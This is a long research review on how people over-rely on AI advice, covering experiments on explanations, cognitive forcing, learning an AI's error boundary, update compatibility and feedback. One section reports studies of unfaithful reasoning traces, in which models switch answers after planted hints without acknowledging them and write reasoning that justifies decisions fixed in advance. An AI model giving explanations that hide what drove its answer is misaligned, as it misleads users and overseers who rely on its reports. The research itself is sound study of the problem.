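People may not check an AI's answer even when they could. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, many people will do neither and accept the AI's answer. They should be more likely to check when the problem is hard to solve but the explanation is easy to check.

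The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path, which crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

As the researchers had predicted, the path did not reduce overreliance in small mazes, 10 squares across. In large mazes, 50 squares across, it did, and people chose the right exit more often. The researchers had also expected a reduction in medium mazes but didn't find one. The account therefore predicts the direction of the effect better than the maze size at which it appears.

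Other participants received the path as written directions, such as "left, up, right". These contain the same proof as a drawn line, yet people who saw them relied on wrong answers as much as people who saw no explanation. This adds to Fok and Weld's theory by showing that an explanation can make an answer verifiable in principle and still be too tedious to use. When the explanation was much easier to check, because the line turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version.

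People also relied less on wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last study, participants could give up some of their pay to see an explanation. They gave up more for drawn paths than for written directions, and more in medium mazes than in small ones.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that this explains the earlier failures. Judging a review is easy, so an explanation saves little work, while the arguments for LSAT answers may have been too hard to follow. That is plausible, but explanations had an unusual advantage in the maze studies, because every wrong answer came with a break in the path that anyone who looked carefully would find. The highlighted praise in the film review has no comparable flaw, so making it easier to read would not reveal the mistake.

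### Making people think first

If people skip the check to save effort, an interface can make skipping harder. Buçinca and colleagues borrowed *cognitive forcing* from medicine, where checklists and required pauses interrupt doctors' snap judgements.

Their participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. It listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for flavour and carbohydrates. Some people saw all this at once, in some cases with a warning when the AI was unsure. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they had to:

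- click a button to see the advice;
- give their own answer before seeing it;
- wait 30 seconds for it to appear.

The study kept data from 199 people. The table shows how often they picked the right ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When people saw the AI's advice from the start, they did no better than guessing on the meals it got wrong. The AI made each of these mistakes by overlooking the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. People could have caught this, because the ingredient was visible in the photograph but missing from the AI's list. The forcing designs reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%, but people using them still did much worse on these meals than people who had no AI.

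Forcing did not improve accuracy across all meals because, as Vasconcelos and colleagues note, it also made people less likely to accept correct advice, which cancelled out the benefit. It did not make people better overall at telling good advice from bad, but a hospital that fears one kind of error far more than the other might still accept the trade-off.

People also rated the forcing designs as more complex, and the more they trusted or liked a system, the worse they tended to do when its advice was wrong. A company that chooses its interface by user ratings could therefore end up with one that encourages overreliance. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped people who enjoy demanding mental work get the whole task right, including the replacement, but it made no significant difference to the whole task for people who enjoy such work less.

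### Learning where the AI fails

When nobody can check an answer, a person can still consider who is more likely to be right, and Fok and Weld think researchers should judge reliance on that basis. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%, following the AI is sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong, although this would be overreliance under the usual definition.

For a team to outperform both the person and the AI working alone, the person must know which kinds of cases the AI gets wrong. An experienced photographer, for example, trusts a camera's automatic exposure except in snow. A person who knows only the AI's overall accuracy will always follow whichever of the two is more accurate overall, so the team does no better than that partner alone.

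In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn an AI's *error boundary*, their term for the division between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. They used a game about a factory line in which an AI called Marvin judges whether each object is defective. The player either accepts Marvin's answer or presses a button to get the correct one. Accepting a right answer earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one loses 16 cents, and pressing the button earns nothing. Accepting therefore makes money on average only if Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right, because at 80% the expected gain equals the expected loss (0.8 × 4 = 0.2 × 16).

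In one version, Marvin failed on small circles. One player first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. After about 45 rounds, the player worked out that colour made no difference and played almost perfectly from then on.

Players scored more when a single rule, such as "red squares", described Marvin's mistakes than when they had to learn two. They also learned better when the rule held every time, and tended to do worse when each object had more features. An AI that is slightly less accurate but makes simple, consistent mistakes may therefore be the better partner.

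*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reached a similar conclusion from a combat game. The researchers made the AI fail in particular situations, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. The paper reports that players who understood this could switch the AI off, but could also use their own units to draw enemies out of that corner so that the AI would work again.

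Trial and error is a poor way to learn when mistakes matter. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers tell users how well the AI performs on particular groups of cases. Users could then watch for the cases it handles badly without first suffering its mistakes, but only if the developers had already found the weakness.

### When an update makes a good partner worse

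A person's knowledge of an AI's mistakes can go out of date when the developer improves the AI. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases, and its user has learned exactly which ones. With the payoffs of the factory game, the user earns $3.20 by accepting those 80 answers and overriding the other 20.

After an update, the AI gets 85 cases right. The update fixes 13 old mistakes but introduces 8 new ones among the cases that the user trusts. If the user keeps accepting the AI's answers on those cases, they accept 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones, and earn 72 × 4 − 8 × 16 = 160 cents. The team's earnings have halved even though the AI is more accurate. If the update had fixed five old mistakes and introduced no new ones, the AI would also have got 85 cases right, and the user would have lost nothing.

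In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the second kind of update *compatible* with the user's experience. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes a test in the factory game, in which Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through 150 rounds. Compatible updates improved the team's results, while incompatible ones made them worse. Performance later settled again, so people could relearn the AI's mistakes, but their results suffered while they did.

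Ordinary retraining does not prevent this. On three high-stakes classification tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that current training methods did not produce compatible updates. They propose penalizing the new version during training for each error on a case that the old version got right. Developers can then choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* reports that they can often make an update more compatible without losing much accuracy. Where the loss would be too great, users would need an explanation of how the AI had changed.

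## Do explanations raise team performance?

People who get an AI's answer with an explanation usually do better than people working alone, but most of the gain seems to come from the answer itself. When researchers compare the same advice with and without an explanation, the average difference in performance is close to zero. Some conclude that explanations matter little, while others reply that most experiments gave people no chance to learn how to use them.

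### Teams against people and against the better partner

Much of the evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. They usually report *Hedges' g*, the difference between two groups' average results divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual results vary), with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation of test scores is 10 points, a g of 0.5 means one group averages about five points higher. The baseline can be the person alone, the AI's answer without an explanation, or the better of the two partners.

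*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Teams did much better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two performed better alone (g = −0.23).

The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. When people were more accurate than the AI, teams beat the better partner (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, they fell well short of it (g = −0.54). One group of researchers ran the same experiment on different tasks, with an equally accurate AI each time:

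| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That would matter a lot in these experiments, because the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to the team's results against either baseline. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to both and more to the division of labour. In *Humans and AI* (2024), MIT Sloan's press release about the work, Vaccaro said that it is sometimes best to leave some tasks entirely to people and others entirely to AI.

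This advice had only weak support at the time. Just three experiments assigned parts of the task to each partner in advance. Their teams did slightly better than the better partner (g = 0.22), but the difference was not significant. The 2026 update on generative AI, by Vaccaro and colleagues, supports the advice better, since teams that divided the work did better against both baselines.

The update also found that teams outperformed people working alone by a wider margin when the AI gave explanations. This seems to contradict the 2024 result, but it is weak evidence that explanations improve people's judgement. The analysis was exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in many other ways. Explanations may also have persuaded people to accept a strong AI's answers, as Bansal and colleagues warned.

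### What an explanation adds to the answer

A better test gives everyone the AI's answer and only some people an explanation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer et al., 2022) pooled nine articles and found that AI with explanations improved people's performance, but found no effect of explanations compared with the AI's predictions alone.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, repeated the analysis with 27 articles. In every task, people chose between fixed options. The comparison with unaided people covered 4,589 participants, and the comparison with people who saw only the AI's answer covered 7,706.

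| People with explained AI compared with | g | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 0.52 | Yes |
| People with the AI's answer only | 0.09 | Yes |
| – studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | No |
| – studies with some concerns | 0.11 | Yes |
| – studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | Yes |

If the standard deviation is 10 points, an effect of 0.09 is less than one point. Even 0.09 may be too high, because the studies with weaker methods found larger effects. Haag rated a study as riskier if, for example, it did not explain how it assigned people to groups, or if it dropped participants afterwards. Without the studies at high risk of bias, the effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. The low-risk studies are compatible with anything from a tiny harm (−0.04) to a small benefit (0.14).

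An average near zero could still hide explanations that help in some tasks and hurt in others. Haag compared three kinds:

- explanations that show which features of the case counted most (g = 0.11);
- explanations that show similar cases (g = 0.07);
- counterfactual explanations, which show what would have changed the AI's answer (g = −0.02).

The differences between them could be due to chance. Haag argues that an explanation's effect depends on whether it suits the task, so the same kind could help with one decision and hinder another. This is plausible and resembles Fok and Weld's view that an explanation helps when it lets people verify the answer.

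But when Haag removed five unusual results, the remaining ones differed little more than chance would predict. The evidence that some explanations help or hurt a great deal therefore comes mainly from those five results.

Individual experiments have produced conflicting results. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) reported a benefit from explanations. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan and Marusich (2020) compared people who had no AI, an AI prediction, or a prediction with an explanation. The prediction tended to help, but they found no conclusive evidence that the explanation did. People could tell to some extent when the AI was wrong, and explanations did not make them significantly better at it.

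The problem persists among experienced professionals. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes an experiment in which nurses rated how concerned they were about intensive-care patients. Compared with working unaided, they did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference.

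An incorrect explanation can also do harm even when the AI's answer is right. In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), an experiment with 160 people, some participants received correct advice with an incorrect explanation. They picked up faulty reasoning about the task, which lowered the team's performance and left them with a worse understanding after the AI's help ended.

### Did people have a chance to learn?

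Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the pooled results underestimate what people and AI can do together. They say most experiments didn't give people *outcome feedback*, the correct answer after each case.

Suppose an AI that reads scans often cites a shadow near the edge of the image, and is usually wrong when it does. A doctor who learns the correct diagnosis after each scan could notice this and start to override the AI when it cites such a shadow. Without this feedback, the doctor would see the same explanations but could not discover which ones to distrust.

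Berger and colleagues went back to the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 gave outcome feedback. The typical study had a single session with no practice cases, and the median number of cases was 30. They then compared teams with the better partner, according to whether people received explanations and feedback:

| Condition | Number of effects | g against the better partner | 95% interval |
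|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The second interval includes zero, so teams with both explanations and feedback may not have done better than the better partner. There is stronger evidence that they did better than teams with explanations alone. Berger and colleagues estimate that difference at 0.60, with a 97% probability that it is above zero. They found no evidence that feedback made a difference in studies without explanations.

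None of the 74 papers randomly assigned who received feedback, so the experiments with feedback may have succeeded for other reasons, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. They checked each of the other factors from the original meta-analysis alongside feedback, and the effects stayed in the same direction. This makes it less likely that any one of those factors explains the result, but several together still could.

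Two of the ten papers with feedback give a more specific reason to doubt that explanations help. In Bansal and colleagues' study, teams beat both the person and the AI working alone, with or without explanations. A result like this raises the average for explanations with feedback even though the explanations added nothing measurable. Alufaisan and Marusich also gave feedback and found no clear benefit from explanations. Berger and colleagues compared teams with the better partner working alone, not with people who saw the AI's answer without an explanation, so their figures can't show how much the explanations added.

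Haag's analysis can't settle the question either. To keep the studies comparable, it left out experiments in which people received explanations only after a task, to help them with the next one. These are some of the experiments in which learning would be easiest to see.

Some direct evidence indicates that people learn during an experiment. Berger and colleagues found three datasets that recorded each decision in order. Over time, people came to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only when they had informative signals to learn from. Averaging over a whole session would hide this improvement because early mistakes count as much as later successes.

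### An experiment that varied both

One study outside the 74 papers, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021), did randomise feedback. It consisted of two online experiments with 1,511 people in total. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event, including how the two had rated each other, and estimated how likely each couple was to want a second date. They first judged 12 couples alone, two of them for practice. They then saw the AI's estimates for the same couples and could revise their own.

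The AI was right about 79% of the time. Some participants also saw a bar chart of the factors that mattered most to the AI in general, some saw a chart of the factors that mattered most for the particular couple, and some saw neither. In three of the six conditions, participants learned after each couple whether the couple had gone on a second date.

Explanations did not measurably improve accuracy in either experiment, and combining them with feedback gave no extra benefit. Feedback improved accuracy in the first experiment but not significantly in the second.

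Feedback did change how people used the advice. Ahn and colleagues measured this with the *weight of advice*:

weight = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI's estimate)

If someone starts at 30%, sees the AI's estimate of 70% and settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. Going past the AI's estimate to 80% gives 1.25, and moving away from it to 20% gives −0.25. Feedback raised the average weight, but it also raised the share of answers that went past the AI's estimate from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it from 3% to 7%.

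Some of this came from people overreacting to single cases. When they followed the AI and later found that their own first estimate had been closer, they trusted it much less and often went against its advice. Such cases will come up regularly with an AI that is right about four times in five, so one of them is little reason to stop relying on it.

This experiment is the most direct evidence against the idea that explanations need feedback to work, but it was a weak test of that idea. People had only ten scored cases to learn from. Whether two people go on a second date also depends on much that their ratings don't show, so one outcome tells us little about whether the AI reasoned well. Berger and colleagues point out that people learn best when feedback is prompt and accurate and they can see the features that predict the answer.

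Feedback of that kind may be rare at work. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) deliberately gave participants none, because professionals often learn the outcome late or never. Experiments without feedback may be realistic for many jobs. If explanations help only people who get feedback, employers might have to provide that feedback in training, using old cases with known answers.

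### Telling people where the AI fails

In *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of warning people about an AI's weak spots. Participants supervised a changing system with the AI's help. One group learned about a specific weakness of the AI, and another did not.

In two experiments, the informed group did better, especially when the AI was wrong. The warning did not lower their trust in the AI once they had worked with it. Rieger and colleagues call the warning explainable AI, but unlike with the explanations in Haag's analysis, people learn from it when to be careful. Those explanations give reasons for a particular answer, and people have to work out whether to believe them.

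Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built IntegrAI, an algorithm that looks for an AI's weak spots automatically and turns what it finds into training material:

1. The researchers record people's answers without the AI, and separately record when people choose to use its answers.
2. The algorithm looks for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little.
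3. A language model describes each group in words. The algorithm then finds cases that the description wrongly includes or leaves out, and the model corrects it.
4. New users learn the resulting rules in a training session, called *onboarding*, before they start work.

The algorithm keeps a group only if it is large enough to matter, the same choice is best for most of its cases, and following the rule would reduce errors compared with what people already do. The last condition excludes rules people already follow. For example, if people already ignore the AI on very dark pictures, a rule to do so would not help them.

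Mozannar and colleagues tested the onboarding method on two tasks. It raised the team's accuracy by 5.2% when people looked for traffic lights in noisy pictures taken from a car, but had no effect when they answered multiple-choice knowledge questions. Showing people recommendations about when to use the AI, without the training, made their results on those questions worse. All participants saw information about how accurate people and the AI were, so knowing the AI's overall accuracy doesn't explain the gain on traffic lights.

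The contrast may depend on how easily people can recognise the cases a rule describes. People can easily see that a picture is dark, but they may not know that a question belongs to a group the AI tends to get wrong. The experiments did not test this explanation.

In earlier work by some of the same researchers, participants had to describe the AI's strong and weak areas themselves, and only half did so accurately. Those who did performed better, although they may simply have been better at the task. This is a reason to give people the rules directly, as IntegrAI does.

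These results are more encouraging than those for explanations of single answers, but they come from far fewer experiments. The method also needs a stable AI, because an update can make the rules outdated, as in the factory game.

### How far the evidence reaches

The 2024 meta-analysis covers experiments only up to mid-2023, so most of them used systems much weaker than today's. About 85% of its effects came from tasks where people chose between fixed options, and only about 10% from tasks where they created something. All 370 effects came from laboratory or online experiments, so they provide little evidence about a programmer who works with the same coding agent for months and can ask it why it made a change.

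The update on generative AI covers newer systems, but only 171 of its 1,955 effects come from experiments that also measured the AI alone. For the rest, nobody can tell whether the team beat its better member. A recent experiment, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), made that comparison. Among people who saw only a prediction, 30% were more accurate than the AI, and the share was similar among people who also read a neutral explanation from a language model. This suggests that better-written explanations have not solved the problem, at least in tasks of this kind.

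### An experiment that could settle the question

To find out whether explanations need feedback, researchers would have to assign people at random to four groups that all see the same AI's answers. One group would see only the answers, one would also get explanations, one would get feedback, and one would get both. The researchers would also test people alone and the AI alone on the same cases. Here are some invented scores, for an AI that gets 80% right alone and people who get 70%:

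| | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76% | 75% |
| Feedback | 78% | 84% |

Explanations lowered people's scores by one point without feedback and raised them by six points with it. Berger and colleagues' account predicts that the difference between these effects, here 6 − (−1) = 7 points, will be above zero. If the last group had scored 77%, explanations would have lowered scores by one point with or without feedback, and the improvement would have come from feedback alone.

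Ahn and colleagues' experiment had this basic structure, but a fairer test would give people more to learn and more time to learn it. The person and the AI should be good at different kinds of cases, since otherwise the best strategy is always to follow the stronger one. The explanations should contain some sign of when the AI is likely to be wrong. People would need perhaps several hundred cases over a few sessions, and the researchers should score the later sessions separately. A final session without feedback would show whether people can still use what they learned.

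The kind of feedback matters too. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) suggests comparing three kinds: feedback on the correct answer, on the AI's accuracy, and on both the person's first judgement and the AI's recommendation. To decide when to override the AI, people need to know how reliable both they and the AI are. If they see only how often the AI is right, they may learn to trust it without learning how reliable they are themselves.

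A fifth group could learn the AI's weak spots at the start and then work without feedback. If this group did as well as the one with explanations and feedback, a hospital that rarely learns the true diagnosis in time to give feedback could instead warn its doctors about the AI's known weaknesses.

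## Do explanations written by language models inform people or persuade them?

Most experiments on explanations have used highlighted words, charts or similar cases. A language model explains its answer in fluent prose, and it can do this for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) used this ability to prepare an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. For 12 factual questions with two possible answers each, they asked ChatGPT to justify the right answer and then the wrong one. It wrote a paragraph of supporting detail every time. Only three of the 12 paragraphs for wrong answers contained internal contradictions.

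An explanation that only persuades will make people accept both right and wrong answers more often, while one that informs will widen the gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. Many explanations probably do some of both, so experiments have to measure the two rates separately.

### Do reasoning traces report what produced the answer?

A fluent explanation may also be wrong about how the model reached its answer. Researchers often test for this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, a faithful reasoning trace should mention the hint.

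In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tried six kinds of hint on 12 openly available reasoning models. Among the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the share in which the trace acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for the least faithful model to 89.9% for the most faithful. Earlier research had found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. All these rates are rough, because three ways of classifying Young's cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

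Many users never see the trace itself. Palod and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary instead. Young found keywords acknowledging a hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers, so someone who read only the answer would usually not have learned about the hint.

A trace can also continue long after the model has settled on an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity, and compared its predictions with those another language model made from the text so far. On questions that mostly required recall, the answer could often be predicted from the internal activity well before it could be predicted from the text. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer became easier to predict from both at a similar pace.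 Models changed direction in the text almost only in responses where the program's prediction also shifted a lot. Traces may therefore be more faithful on hard questions, where people most need help.

Models can decide on actions early too. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would use a tool. When they altered its internal state to change the decision, the model often wrote reasoning that justified the new choice.

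Even when a trace affects the answer, readers may not be able to tell which parts mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, repeatedly restarted a model from each step of its reasoning and counted how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, two steps raised the possibility of a mistake in almost the same words. One made no difference, but in the other the model found a sign error, and the chance of reaching the final answer rose from about 52% to 94%. Language models asked to identify the important steps did better than a simple baseline but missed much of what the measurements showed. The study did not test human readers.

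Planted hints are artificial, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to real users' prompts. They judged an explanation by whether it predicted how the model would respond if the prompt changed. For example, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. This supports the explanation that the names caused the mistake.

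Most of these tests used models that answered without a reasoning trace. In reasoning models, the researchers still found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict from the trace. They also trained models to predict whether a change to the prompt would change the models' own answers, which improved the predictions even on new kinds of prompts. Training models to write full explanations of their behaviour gave mixed results.

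### Faithful explanations and useful ones

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its *plausibility* (how coherent it seems) and its *utility* (whether it helps someone achieve a goal). An explanation can have any of these qualities without the others.

The path that an AI draws through a maze to justify a guess is useful even though it isn't faithful. A faithful explanation may not be useful. If a model truthfully reports that it chose B because the user seemed to favour B, the user still doesn't know whether B is right.

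Faithfulness matters most to people who want to know how the AI will behave in other cases, or who edit its reasoning to try to change what it does. For someone deciding whether to accept a single answer, faithfulness matters less than whether the explanation helps them judge that answer. Experiments with readers directly test whether explanations help in this way.

### Exam problems that most readers couldn't solve

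Palod and colleagues gave 125 high-school graduates problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants had studied these subjects, but few could solve problems this hard. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

Each of the five conditions had 25 people. One group saw only the answer. The other four groups also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, a rationale arguing that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer.

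| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| One-sided rationale | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided rationales are persuasive but not informative, because they lead people to accept more answers, right or wrong. The table only partly supports this. The one-sided rationale raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points and of right answers by about 14. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points without raising acceptance of wrong ones, as an informative explanation would.

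The paper's own measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, also fits its conclusion poorly. It was highest when people saw no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% when they saw the trace and 40.9% when they saw arguments for and against. Palod and colleagues suggest that people without an explanation knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones. If so, the explanations must have helped the people who saw them to tell the difference.

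The case for showing both sides is that people accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones than they did with no explanation. The summary was the only other format with both effects, and they were smaller. But each figure in the table comes from only about 100 judgements, so chance could easily account for a 7-point drop in accepted wrong answers. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 15-point rise in accepted right answers with traces, but it is still possible.

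People also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The one-sided rationales did best: people rated 83% of them helpful, compared with 56.5% of traces. But a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written the rationales after the AI answered. Readers evidently could not tell a plausible account of the AI's reasoning from a faithful one.

These ratings suggest how a trace can both inform and mislead. People accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and only 36% when they didn't. The paper's figures imply that about 45% of the answers with traces rated helpful were wrong, compared with about 56% of those with traces rated unhelpful. An unhelpful trace was therefore a weak sign that the answer was wrong, but people acted as if it were a strong one. Some may also have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided that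 the answer was wrong.

### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that explanations helped with one kind of task but not another. In the first experiment, 27 students were given visual puzzles, each a pattern with a missing panel to work out. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. The explanation was either a paragraph from a language model or a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI.

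Students' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation. A second experiment with 100 people also found that explanations added nothing measurable beyond the AI's answer.

The researchers then gave 80 students, 20 in each condition, ten questions from the LSAT. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, and the researchers chose the questions so that six answers were right and four were wrong. The expert explanations came from the earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations had not measurably helped.

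| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students who read the language model's explanations were the only group to score above the AI's own 60%. They beat the answer-only group by 24 points. About 16 of those points came from agreeing with the AI more often when it was right, which persuasion could explain. The other 8 came from correcting more of its mistakes, which persuasion alone would have made less likely. These students still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

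This is the best evidence so far that explanations from a language model can inform people, but it rests on very few cases. With 20 students and four wrong answers, the improvement in error correction amounts to 38 corrections out of 80 instead of 22. All the students saw the same four mistakes, so the result may depend on how easy those were to spot. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction, probably because of a copying error, so it is unclear how reliable the difference in error correction is.

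### When the reader knows something the AI doesn't

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) gave people information that the AI lacked. The 752 participants played hiring managers and judged 40 candidates each. For the first 20, both they and the AI had ratings for education and experience. For the last 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, which counted more than either of the others. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating.

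Participants made an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. Some also saw the AI's reasoning, in a brief or extensive version. For the last 20 candidates, participants agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning, and 81.7% with extensive reasoning, so the length of the reasoning made almost no difference to agreement.

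Information about personality fit improved people's accuracy by 18.2 points when they saw no reasoning, but by only 16.2 points with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning. The AI's reasoning contained nothing about personality fit, so it gave people no grounds to discount that information. This is clear evidence of persuasion, although the effect was small and people still used the information well. For the first 20 candidates, where the AI was the better judge, seeing its reasoning made people slightly more accurate.

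### Missing steps and confident wording

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice errors in an AI's explanations. Each of 800 people saw a picture and a short description of one situation, together with an AI's reasoning about whether it was morally acceptable, and said whether the reasoning contained an error. The researchers had left some of the reasoning intact and put a single kind of error into the rest.

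| Reasoning | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No error added | 15.5% |
| Important step left out | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

To spot a missing step, a reader has to think of it unprompted, whereas a contradiction or an invented detail is visible in the text. Some participants may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to state. Missing steps were the most common error when the researchers examined reasoning that six AI models had produced on their own.

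People who noticed an error trusted the AI much less, while those who missed one trusted it about as much as people who had read sound reasoning. This suggests that people were willing to trust the AI less but often overlooked its errors.

Park and colleagues also varied how confident the explanations sounded. Hedged versions used words such as "might" and "perhaps", while confident ones used words such as "definitely" and "obvious". People reported errors in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Their trust in the AI hardly changed, so a survey of trust would not have revealed the effect. These percentages seem to include the sound explanations, since people reported errors in about 58% of the flawed ones overall. Confident wording may therefore have reduced false alarms as well as correct reports.

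Using another AI to check explanations has a similar weakness. The researchers asked six models to look for the same errors, and missing steps were again the hardest to find. When they told a model specifically to look for missing steps, it found 90% of them but also reported an error in half of the sound explanations.

### Sources and contradictions

An AI can show people where to check its answer instead of giving more reasons. In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer questions with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. They varied whether its answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

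| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones even without an explanation, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, but more for right ones. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

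Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of their benefit when the AI was wrong. People who saw an explanation were also much less likely to say they would ask a follow-up question. However, if people behaved as they did here, explanations alone would give higher overall accuracy than sources alone once the AI was right more than about 75% of the time.

The sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. More careful people may have been more likely to open one, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which is not always true of the sources that AI systems give.

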